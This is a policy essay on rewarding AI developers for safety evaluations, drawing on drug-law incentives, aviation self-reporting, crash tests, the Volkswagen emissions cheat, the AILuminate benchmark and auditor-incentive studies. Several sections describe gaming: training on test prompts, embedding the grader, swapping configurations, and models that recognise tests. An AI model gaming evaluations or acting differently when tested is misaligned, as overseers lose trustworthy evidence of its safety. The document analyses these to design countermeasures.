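Companies help write the FDA's requests, usually by submitting a proposal. The FDA then either issues a request or explains why the proposal is inadequate. Between July 2017 and June 2020, it received 170 proposals and issued 48 requests, on average 261 days after the first proposal, according to the FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress. Over the five years to June 2020, companies accepted 92 of 96 requests. They declined the other four, objecting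 to the study designs, to extra studies the law did not require, to the lack of time before their protection expired, or to studies they doubted were feasible.

The FDA concludes that it requests studies that companies are willing to conduct. This could reflect good preparation, but the agency could also be leaving out studies that companies would refuse. Anyone can check, because the agency publishes its requests for drugs that earn the extension.

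#### How much of the progress did the reward cause?

A second law requires companies to study many new drugs in children and offers no reward. The FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) counts 1,313 label changes between 1998 and 2024. The mandatory law alone accounted for 838 (64%), the incentive alone for 261 (20%), and both together for 132 (10%). The rest came from an earlier rule and a public research programme for drugs without patents. Dionna Green, director of the FDA's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics, concluded at the agency's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025) that the power to require studies drives drug development for children much more than the incentive does.

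The count understates what the incentive adds. The mandate covers only the uses for which a company seeks approval in adults, and it exempts most drugs for rare diseases. A written request can cover both. Deadlines are also a problem under the mandate. Speaking for the American Academy of Pediatrics at the same meeting, Anjali Deshmukh complained that too many companies finish required studies late, ask for repeated extensions or ignore the requirement. The FDA granted about 70% of the extension requests it decided between 2015 and mid-2020. By contrast, a company that misses the deadline in a written request risks losing its six months.

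A change to a drug's label measures only the information added, which may be a dose, a warning or a finding that the drug does not help. The benefit to children depends on what doctors do with that information.

#### Was the reward too large?

The extra six months apply to adult sales, so their value depends little on the cost or importance of the studies in children. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the reward's value for four cancer drugs.

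| Drug | Extra revenue from six months | Approved for children? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruxolitinib | $741 million | No |
| Dasatinib | $389 million | Yes |
| Sunitinib | $65 million | No |
| Eribulin | $42 million | No |

The trials cost an average of $39 million per drug, including the cost of capital, and the reward brought in an average of $309 million. Three of the four drugs earned the reward without gaining approval for children, which the law intends to allow. Sarpatwari and colleagues had to estimate some of the costs and how many sales cheaper copies would have taken. A publicly supported research network ran nine of the twelve trials, so other trials might cost companies more.

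*Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, which presents the industry's perspective, summarises an earlier analysis, from 2007, that covered a wider range of drugs. According to this summary, the analysis found that the programme paid far too much for best-selling drugs, while some companies lost money on the trials. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to study the drugs that adults buy most, regardless of what children need.

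The European Union also offers six months of extra protection, but as compensation for mandatory studies. *Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 on medicinal products for paediatric use* requires a company to complete an agreed plan and include the results in the product information. The reward again depends on conducting the studies, not on a favourable result.

### Limited immunity for reporting mistakes

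A test-based reward can also take the form of a lighter penalty. Since the 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has encouraged pilots and other aviation workers to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. They send the reports to the space agency NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them. A pilot who broke a rule may still receive a formal finding of violation, but the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lists them:

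- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she learned of it or should have.

NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It then removes identifying details from the report. The FAA does not ask for the reports and cannot use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

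A pilot gains nothing by downplaying the violation, because the FAA must rely on other evidence to decide whether it was inadvertent. But the returned slip proves only that the pilot filed a report, so a pilot who wants only the protection can write two vague sentences. The waiver also gives little benefit to a pilot who is sure nobody noticed the mistake. For both reasons, the number of reports doesn't reliably indicate the number of mistakes.

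NASA (2021) has presented the system as a model for other fields. A similar waiver could encourage AI developers to correct false scores that they otherwise have little reason to correct. Suppose a company discovers that its published refusal rate was too high because some test requests were accidentally included in the training data. If it reported the error within ten days, a regulator could take back the unearned reward but impose no fine. Anonymity would be harder to provide than it is for pilots, who number in the many thousands, because there are so few leading AI models that a report about one would often reveal which company had sent it.

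### What a developer gains from a thorough test

The drug and aviation programmes work because someone specifies what earns the reward. The AI model in the earlier example succeeds at a break-in once in fifty attempts, so 200 attempts raise the chance of revealing the capability to 98%. The table shows the developer's expected gain after costs if each attempt costs $1,000 and the government offers $1 million.

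| What earns the $1 million | Gain from 1 attempt | Gain from 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A test that finds no break-in | $979,000 | −$182,000 |
| Any reported test | $999,000 | $800,000 |
| A reported test of at least 200 attempts | −$1,000 | $800,000 |

If the reward pays for a clean result, the developer loses money by testing thoroughly. Paying for any reported test removes the reason to lie, but the developer still does best with a single attempt. Only the reward with a specification makes the thorough test the better choice, and it leaves the developer $800,000 ahead whether or not the model breaks in.

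However, the reward is rarely the only thing at stake. A drug that fails in children still sells to adults, so a bad result costs its maker little. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay its main product. If the developer sees a 10% chance that the test will force a delay costing $20 million, its expected loss of $2 million outweighs the $800,000, and it will decline the test. The government could persuade it by raising the reward above $2.2 million. But although a test-based reward adds no motive to falsify the results, it doesn't remove existing ones, and a developer that accepted would still have a $20 million reason to secretly undermine the test.

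A reward for doing the test properly also pays nothing for safety itself. A chatbot that refuses 60% of dangerous requests earns its developer as much as one that refuses 99%. Safety improves only if customers, courts or regulators respond to the published result, or if the developer fixes the problems it finds. A reward for the score pays for improvement directly, and is the better choice when the developer has few ways to raise the score except by making the system safer.

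The better reward depends on the type of evaluation. In a test of safeguards, a high score on fresh requests is evidence that the protections work, so a modest reward that rises with the score may be reasonable. In a test of dangerous capabilities, weak testing produces the favourable result, so it makes more sense to reward a thorough search.

### A written request for an AI model

Suppose a government agency wants to know whether a new AI model can break into a company's network without human help. It could adapt the FDA's procedure as follows:

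1. The agency sends the developer a written request. It names the exact version of the model, with its safeguards switched off, and the tools the model may use. It asks for 20 attempts at each of ten simulated networks, with up to eight hours per attempt.
2. The developer has 30 days to agree or to decline with reasons. The FDA's 180 days would be too long in a field where a newer model might replace this one in the meantime.
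3. The developer first tries its method on an older model that outside evaluators have already tested. If they got that model into six of the ten networks and the developer gets it into only two, the method is too weak and the developer must improve it.
4. The developer tests the new model and submits a log of every attempt, including any that it abandoned.
5. The agency checks whether the test fairly responds to the request, uses sound methods and includes a complete report. It does not consider whether the model succeeded.
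6. The agency pays the same amount either way. It publishes the result alongside the model's documentation, without details that would help an attacker.

The request has to rule out obvious shortcuts. If it asked for 200 attempts without specifying how long each should be allowed to run, a developer could stop each one after five minutes. The agency cannot anticipate every shortcut, so it would also need discretion to reject a test that followed the wording but plainly was not a serious attempt. The FDA can appeal to accepted principles for running a clinical trial, but AI evaluators agree on less, so a developer could dispute a rejection more easily. Comparing the results with those of an older model would help, because a number would replace part of the argument about effort. The agency would still need the full logs from both models, because the comparison would not show whether the developer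 had tried less hard on the new one.

Longer market protection would not work well as a reward in AI, where patents do less to keep competitors out. A fixed payment would also avoid the drug programme's tendency to pay most for best-sellers. The 200 attempts above would cost $200,000. A reward of 0.1% of annual revenue would pay $20 million, a hundred times that cost, to a developer with $20 billion in revenue. A developer with $50 million in revenue would receive only $50,000 and lose $150,000 by taking part. The agency could instead pay every developer the estimated cost of the test plus a margin, and increase the margin for tests that developers often decline.

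The agency would also have to avoid requesting only tests that developers like. If it published every request, including those developers refuse, outside experts could see which dangers no developer had agreed to test for.

Finally, the government could require the basic tests and pay only for more demanding ones, which would avoid wasting rewards on tests that are already compulsory. American drug law allows this waste. A written request may include studies that the company already has to carry out, so the company can earn six months of extra sales partly for obeying the law.

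## How can a test stay informative once a reward depends on it?

Once a government pays for high scores on a test of safeguards, developers have a reason to study the test as closely as the dangers it covers. The government can hide the questions, set a separate minimum for each hazard, test the product without warning, and take the money back if a later check contradicts the score. Each of these measures blocks some kinds of gaming but has drawbacks.

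### Hidden questions

AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, keeps 12,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train their chatbots on them (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and chemical or nuclear weapons. Developers can prepare with another 12,000 practice prompts, which MLCommons drew at random from the same pool.

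The shared pool helps to expose a developer that trains on the practice prompts. A chatbot that gives unsafe replies to 1% of the practice prompts should do so for about 1% of the secret prompts, because chance alone would typically make the two rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the rate on the secret prompts is 2%, the developer has probably tuned the chatbot to the practice prompts.

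MLCommons also hides the AI models that grade the replies. A developer with a copy of the grader could build it into the chatbot and block every reply the grader would mark as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect score, but any dangerous replies the grader wrongly accepts would still reach users.

When MLCommons tests a chatbot online, its secret prompts usually pass through the developer's own servers. MLCommons warns in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. It therefore commissioned reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set.

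### Renewing the questions

According to *Position* (2026), LiveBench, a benchmark of general ability, takes its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and replaces about a sixth of them each month. The whole test therefore changes about every six months.

Replacing test requests gradually lowers an inflated score slowly. In the earlier example, a chatbot with a true refusal rate of 88% scores 500 out of 500 after its developer trains it on the test requests, and the bonus requires 450. If the evaluator replaces a sixth of the original requests each month, the chatbot will score about 490 after one month, 470 after three and 450 after five, even if the developer never sees a new request. Scoring the new requests separately would expose the problem in the first month, because the chatbot would refuse all 417 of the old requests but only about 73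 of the 83 new ones.

Renewing a test also makes its results harder to compare over time. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between results from the same version of the benchmark in the same language. A government that pays for improvement since last year would need a way to link the versions. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which concerns AI in business, proposes running the old and new tests side by side for 90 days and using the overlap to join the two series, much as statisticians do with consumer prices.

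That method would preserve score gains from past gaming. If developers had trained on the old questions, their models' scores would fall on the new test, and the evaluator would attribute the whole fall to harder questions when linking the two tests' scores. The evaluator could reduce this error by calculating the link from models whose developers had no access to the old questions.

Hidden questions can even make a score less informative. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. They compared developers' scores on each benchmark with how well the developers' real abilities served the customers whose needs that benchmark most closely matched. Making all the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on three.

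The gaps widened because the private questions rewarded a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones. On a medical benchmark, for instance, the private version gave less credit for knowledge and more for reasoning. Developers in the simulation had invested heavily in reasoning, so their scores rose even though they served customers no better. When both sets of questions rewarded the same mix, the consistent pattern disappeared.

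Dave and colleagues chose the skills, the customers' needs and how privacy works in their model, and they stress that it does not predict how any real market will behave. But their result supports drawing hidden questions from the same pool as the practice questions, as MLCommons does, rather than writing a separate secret test.

### The passenger's side of the car

Hiding questions about one hazard does not help with hazards the test leaves out. For example, in 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that rates cars, introduced a small-overlap crash test, in which the outer quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. These crashes are dangerous because they bypass the main structure that absorbs frontal impacts. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because a car on the road always has a driver but not always a passenger.

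IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS next crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. One performed well enough for a good rating, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test. Mueller and Nolan's *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (2016) is the engineering study behind these results.

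Seven SUVs are a small sample, and the differences in two of them were within the normal variation between crashes. But another comparison makes it more likely that the manufacturers were designing for the test. IIHS also ran an older test, which strikes 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of two of the same SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run a similar test on that side of the car, so a manufacturer that sells the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. In contrast, only IIHS ran the small-overlap test at the time.

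The manufacturers made drivers safer, so their response was not gaming. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But a family that assumed a "good" rating covered the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger seat.

IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in an early round had a poor or marginal structure. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. Those SUVs were not the seven original vehicles retested, so the figures do not measure exactly how much the new test achieved.

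### A minimum for each hazard

Chatbots, too, can do well on a standard test and worse outside it. AILuminate's standard prompts imitate people who ask for dangerous help directly or with a simple pretext, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on them. MLCommons reports that all 39 models tested did worse than in the standard test when testers used jailbreaks to get around their safeguards. A reward tied only to the standard grade would not reward developers for closing that gap.

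Adding a measure helps only if a good result on another measure cannot make up for a bad result on the new one. AILuminate's overall grade combines a chatbot's replies on all 12 hazards and compares the share that are unsafe with a reference system's share. A chatbot earns "Good" if its share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's. For example, suppose the reference system gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts on every hazard, and a chatbot has the following results.

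| Hazard | Unsafe replies | Share | Compared with the reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, nuclear and similar weapons | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 10 times | Poor |
| Each of the other 11 hazards | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | Half | Very Good |
| Overall | 310 of 12,000 | 2.6% | 1.3 times | Good |

A buyer who paid for the overall grade would reward a chatbot that helps with a fifth of requests about weapons. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, so the buyer could require at least "Good" on all 12. Developers then couldn't make up for neglecting a difficult hazard by doing well on easy ones.

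Separate minimums increase the risk that a safe chatbot fails by bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of missing each of 12 minimums, and the chances are independent, it will miss at least one 46% of the time. To reduce this risk, an evaluator could use more prompts for each hazard or allow one retest on fresh prompts for any hazard where the chatbot narrowly failed. Unlimited retests would again let developers keep trying until they got lucky.

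AILuminate does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refuses everything could meet every minimum. MLCommons accepts this, although it expects such systems to be rare. A buyer who offers a large reward should not rely on that expectation and should add a minimum for answering harmless questions.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showing that it meets pollution limits, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. The reward for passing is therefore access to the market. Volkswagen got certificates for about 590,000 diesel cars by using software that recognised the official test.

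The official test followed a fixed procedure, so Volkswagen's software could easily recognise it. According to the EPA's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used signals including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the car turned its pollution controls fully on, then turned them down in normal driving.

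The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, those with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the limit and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015) summarises the EPA's early findings on the smaller engines and gives a range of 10 to 40 times the limit. Even at the low end of that range, the laboratory result was useless as a guide to how much these cars polluted on the road.

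Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring something the certificate did not depend on. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, studied the cars' emissions in use. Their results led regulators to investigate, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers that it would add evaluations to its testing to look for such software. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reproduces the letter.

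The European Union went further and made road testing part of approval. Its regulators had begun work on this before the scandal, because many diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. European manufacturers could exploit the old laboratory test without secret software, by tuning an engine to the test's gentle, predictable pattern of speeds. Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test in ordinary traffic, where portable equipment measures their emissions in towns, on country roads and on motorways.

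Road tests are less precise than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and drivers vary and portable instruments are less accurate. The EU initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. This allowance protected manufacturers from unlucky results, but it also let them sell cars that actually exceeded the limit. The EU also kept the laboratory test, which makes cars easier to compare.

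### Testing the chatbot that people use

A developer could submit a carefully configured chatbot for evaluation and sell a different one. Under AILuminate's rules, a developer that advertises a result must keep the same model, standing instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested. MLCommons treats a chatbot as a new system after any change that affects its replies, even a change to the setting that controls their randomness.

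A strict version of this rule could harm safety. Developers update chatbots often, and a developer that finds a dangerous flaw might delay fixing it if the fix would cost the chatbot its grade and the developer its reward. A government could let the developer keep the reward for a short period after a safety fix, as long as the new version then passes a retest.

Differences between test results and everyday behavior can arise without any intent to deceive. Evaluators usually send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program use another, while most people use a chatbot's website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through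 the API. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as that between two successive versions.

Wang and colleagues matched each website to the closest model available through the API, but could not confirm that the two models were the same. They also did not test refusals of dangerous requests. A website may have extra filters that make it safer than the API, so the gap could reverse on a test like AILuminate. Either way, an API result is weak evidence about the website, and a reward for a safe chatbot should depend at least partly on tests of the version the public uses.

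The study also shows how an evaluator could test without warning. Wang and colleagues opened new anonymous accounts, turned off memory and used a fresh chat for every prompt. A buyer could do the same at unpredictable times. This would prevent a developer from loading a safer version for an announced test. It would also make it harder for the model to recognise the test, as some models can.

Unannounced testing is slow. To stay within the companies' limits, Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 prompts in three hours, and at that rate AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would take ten days. A developer may also notice and suspend an account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests. But a small random sample of prompts, spread over many accounts, would often show whether the official result was badly wrong. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to run unannounced, because the evaluator usually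 needs the developer's help to switch off the safeguards.

### How often would an audit have to catch gaming?

Checks after the reward matter only if the developer has something to lose. Let gaming cost the developer c and win a reward R. An audit catches the gaming with probability p, takes back R and adds a fine F. The developer keeps the reward with probability 1 − p and pays the fine with probability p, so its expected profit is

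(1 − p)R − pF − c = R − c − p(R + F).

Gaming is unprofitable when p exceeds (R − c)/(R + F). The table uses R = 10 and c = 1. Its last column shows the threshold without clawback, when the government can impose a fine but cannot take back the reward.

| Fine (F) | Threshold with clawback | Threshold without clawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | None is high enough |
| 10 | 45% | 90% |
| 20 | 30% | 45% |
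| 80 | 10% | 11% |

Clawback alone is a weak deterrent, because a developer that loses only what it gained can still expect to profit from gaming unless it is almost certain to be caught. Adding a moderate fine deters gaming much more. Once the fine is several times the reward, clawback adds little deterrence, although it still lets the government recover what it paid for a false result.

The other design measures also reduce the need for audits. If hidden questions raise the cost of gaming from 1 to 5, the threshold with a fine of 20 falls from 30% to 17%. An honest alternative also lowers the threshold. If the developer could earn the reward through real safety work costing 7, for a profit of 3, gaming would be worthwhile only if it earned more than 3. Even if gaming still cost only 1, the threshold would fall from 30% to 20%.

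#### What makes an audit likely to work

The chance of detection depends on both how large audits are and how often they happen. The chatbot trained on the test requests still refuses only 88% of fresh ones, just short of the 90% the reward requires. An auditor cannot take the reward back after every result below 90%, because a chatbot that truly refuses 90% of requests would score lower than that in almost half of audits.

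If the reward is clawed back only when a chatbot refuses fewer than 430 of 500 fresh requests, a chatbot that refuses 90% of such requests would lose the reward less than 1% of the time. But the audit would catch the chatbot that refuses 88% only about 8% of the time. With R = 10 and c = 1, deterring the developer of the 88% chatbot would take a fine of more than 100. An audit with 5,000 requests and a cut-off of 4,440 would still wrongly claw back the honest developer's reward less than 1% of the time, and it would catch the 88% chatbot about 96% of the time. With a fine of 20, the government could then audit one developer in three at random and still deter gaming.

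Volkswagen's case shows that even large penalties may not deter cheating. The company agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, which also covered some customs and financial claims. That is about $7,300 per car, not counting a separate settlement worth billions. If cheating was worth $2,000 per car, which is a guess, and cost almost nothing, a company that expected this penalty would still have profited on average if its chance of being caught was below about 22%. A manager who thought nobody would ever measure the cars on the road might have put the chance far lower.

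#### Paying later

A company may spend its reward, or go bankrupt, before an audit exposes the gaming. Paying the reward later avoids having to recover the money and allows more time for evidence to appear. If outsiders have a 15% chance of discovering the gaming each year, they have a 39% chance of discovering it within three years. With a fine of 20, waiting three years passes the 30% threshold, but waiting one year does not.

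Delaying the reward costs developers money, especially small ones that need cash to pay for safety work. To a company that must earn 10% a year on its capital, a reward of 10 in three years is worth about 7.5 today, so the government would have to promise about 13.3 to match the incentive of 10 paid now. The government could reduce this cost by paying half at once and holding back the rest.

Even three years might be too short. Volkswagen's software was in cars from the 2009 model year, and the EPA did not accuse the company until 2015. But a developer may withdraw an AI model within a year or two, so a contract with delayed payment would have to require the developer to preserve the exact system that earned the reward so that auditors could still test it.

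MLCommons can respond to rule-breaking on its AILuminate benchmark by publicly correcting the record, restricting the use of its trademarks or permanently banning a system, but it has no rewards to take back. It checks compliance partly through periodic declarations from developers. MLCommons believes that there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark". If a government paid developers for good grades, they would have such an incentive, and their declarations would be weak protection against cheating.

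A ban penalizes a developer only if the developer expects to gain from future grades. Banning a leading company is also hard, because buyers would lose information about a widely used product. AILuminate's rules allow a permanent ban even for accidental violations, which could discourage developers from reporting their own mistakes. A waiver like the one for American pilots would encourage them to report.

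### Can a developer contest a secret test?

A developer that fails AILuminate's official test receives a report of its grades but cannot see which prompts its system failed or how the grader judged the replies. Only the practice tests provide these details. MLCommons invites developers who disagree with an official result to send an email.

This may be adequate for a voluntary benchmark, but it would be a poor way to decide who receives public money or legal protection. Ghosh and colleagues believe the grader's mistakes are the largest source of error in the results. They designed the grader to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so it often marks safe replies as unsafe. The margin of error can span more than one grade. Because the grader also judges the reference system, much of its bias toward marking replies unsafe cancels out when AILuminate compares a tested system with the reference.

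The bias does not cancel out for the top grade, because "Excellent" is reserved for chatbots that reply unsafely to no more than 0.1% of prompts, however the reference system performs. A perfectly safe chatbot would miss that grade if the grader wrongly marked 13 of its 12,000 replies as unsafe. Its developer could lose a reward for the top grade solely because of the evaluator's errors and have no way to prove it.

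The danger is greater for newer tests. MLCommons warned that the grader in a draft of its jailbreak benchmark still made too many errors for high-stakes decisions. A government could publish results from such a test without yet rewarding them.

Developers also need to know what the rules forbid. AILuminate's rules discourage techniques that raise a score without a matching gain in safety, such as analysing the topics within each hazard and tuning a chatbot to refuse questions about them. But training on new requests about a listed topic can also make a chatbot safer, as in the earlier example of weapons and computer crime. If a ban or fine depends on which kind of training a developer did, the evaluator should publish examples of permitted and forbidden preparation, and give the developer a hearing before punishing it.

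Most of the standard can be public without making the test easier to game. MLCommons already publishes its hazard definitions, its guidance for judging replies and some of the practice prompts. A developer needs to know that advice on building a bomb counts as unsafe, but not the exact wording of the request. The pass mark should also be fixed in advance, because AILuminate's reference system is likely to improve over time. That usefully raises the standard, but an unchanged chatbot could earn a lower grade on a later version of the test.

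Contesting a result would require access to some of the secret material. An independent reviewer could read the failed prompts and replies, have people who don't know which company was involved grade them again, and correct the score. The developer would have to trust the reviewer, but the prompts would remain secret.

The evaluator could also show the developer a random sample of its chatbot's failures. If the chatbot failed 240 prompts and the developer saw a tenth of them, it would see 24, or 0.2% of the official set. Even if 20 developers appealed and each saw a different 24, the evaluator would have to replace only 4% of the prompts. A fee for appealing, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would discourage developers from appealing just to collect prompts. For jailbreaks, the sample might have to go only to the reviewer, because publishing a working attack could help someone use it.

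## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Hidden questions and surprise tests only help if the evaluator wants an accurate result. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. The evaluator can be lenient without lying, by making fewer attempts, accepting the developer's choice of tests or describing a serious weakness as a minor one.

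An evaluator that writes a critical report can risk losing future business that is large compared with its fee. For example, an evaluator might earn a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expect to keep the client for five years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client from 10% to 60%, writing it would cost the evaluator about $2.5 million on average. Other clients may also read the report and hire a different evaluator.

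Leaving evaluation to the developers is no better. An article in Fortune (2026) criticizes AI companies for deciding what counts as passing for their own models, and compares this to letting Boeing alone decide whether a plane with a structural problem is ready to fly.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known example of this conflict. Banks that bundled home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and a triple-A rating let them sell the securities to cautious investors such as pension funds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay for the one it liked. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a US government inquiry, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide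 at once. An agency working for investors might have made the same mistake, so the conflict of interest does not explain all of the failed ratings.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in India separates the two explanations better, because it changed the auditors' incentives and left their methods alone. In Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

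The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for the new system, and the others carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
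- In the second year, part of the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the back-checks showed that 59% did.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants, and most of it came from the worst polluters. The plants were not paid to clean up, and probably did so because the regulator, which could fine or close them, would now see something close to the real figures.

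#### What can the experiment credit?

Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, the four changes together almost certainly caused the improvement. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in the auditors' skill or honesty cannot explain the result.

The design cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The pool's fee was also above the usual market price, so some auditors may have been able to afford a proper audit for the first time. Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, because by then the auditors also had a year's experience of back-checks. A government that copied the random assignment but left out the back-checks could not count on the same improvement.

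How well this transfers to AI depends on what the evaluator measures and how many developers there are. A second evaluator can send 500 fresh requests to the same version of a chatbot, much as a second engineer can put an instrument in the same chimney. A judgment about whether a company's staff would dare to halt a release is much harder to repeat. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers. An evaluator randomly assigned to a developer this year will probably meet it again soon, and may hope to work for it in another role.

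### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Auditors in Gujarat were rewarded for accuracy, whether the plant was clean or dirty. A government could instead use a simpler rule that pays evaluators only when they catch an unsafe developer. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) calls this a "bounty incentive" and uses a game-theory model to argue that it can leave developers less safe. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", which pay evaluators every time unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

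In the model, pairs of developers race to bring a new AI capability to market. A developer that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If an evaluator catches a developer skipping safety work, the developer has to slow down.

An example with illustrative numbers shows why the evaluator matters. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to a developer that wins at the safe speed, leaving aside the cost of the safety work. Two careful developers each win half the time, so each expects 0.5. A developer that skips safety moves 1.5 times as fast and beats a careful rival. In the model, the prize is then worth 1.5 to that developer because it wins sooner. With a 40% chance of disaster, the developer's expected gain is 0.9. If both skip safety, each expects only 0.45. Both would do better if both were careful, but each can gain by skipping safety.

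If an evaluator catches an unsafe developer with probability d and stops it completely, skipping safety against a careful rival is worth 0.9(1 − d). This falls below 0.5 when d is more than about 44%, and each developer then does best by being careful, whatever its rival does.

The evaluator decides whether to invest in good testing, and the developers see its choice before they decide how to behave. The next table gives the evaluator's profit if the government's payment is 2 and the government discovers every miss. In this example, good testing costs 1 and catches 80% of unsafe developers, while careless testing costs nothing and catches none.

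| How developers behave | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, careless testing | Vigilant, good testing | Vigilant, careless testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safe only if the testing is good | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Bounties fail in the middle row because a good evaluator deters developers from working unsafely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses what it spent on testing. It does better by being careless, but then developers stop being careful. Vigilant incentives pay the evaluator for deterring unsafe work as well as for catching it. A flat fee for every evaluation would not help, because a careless evaluator would collect it too.

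In the bottom row, where developers are always safe, vigilant incentives favour the careless evaluator. This does no harm in the model because those developers don't need watching, but a real government wouldn't know which row described its developers.

Vigilant incentives also depend on the government finding the misses. If it finds a share q of them, a careless evaluator in the middle row earns 2(1 − q) on average and a good one earns 1, so the government has to find more than half for good evaluators to earn more. Doubling the payment to 4 would lower that threshold to a quarter. But Bova and colleagues advise against very generous payments because they lead to over-regulation, in which evaluators slow down developers whose work carries little risk.

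#### The model's assumptions

The model assumes that every developer must use a licensed evaluator and can see how good it is. Its 50 evaluators and 50 developers gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. The real market for the most advanced AI has far fewer evaluators and developers.

In the basic version of the model, social welfare is the sum of the developers' payoffs, which leaves out harm to people outside the companies. If the chance of disaster in the example were 20% instead of 40%, a developer cutting corners would expect a payoff of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the gamble would count as worth taking however much outsiders might suffer. Bova and colleagues accept that large harms to outsiders are a reason to put safety first.

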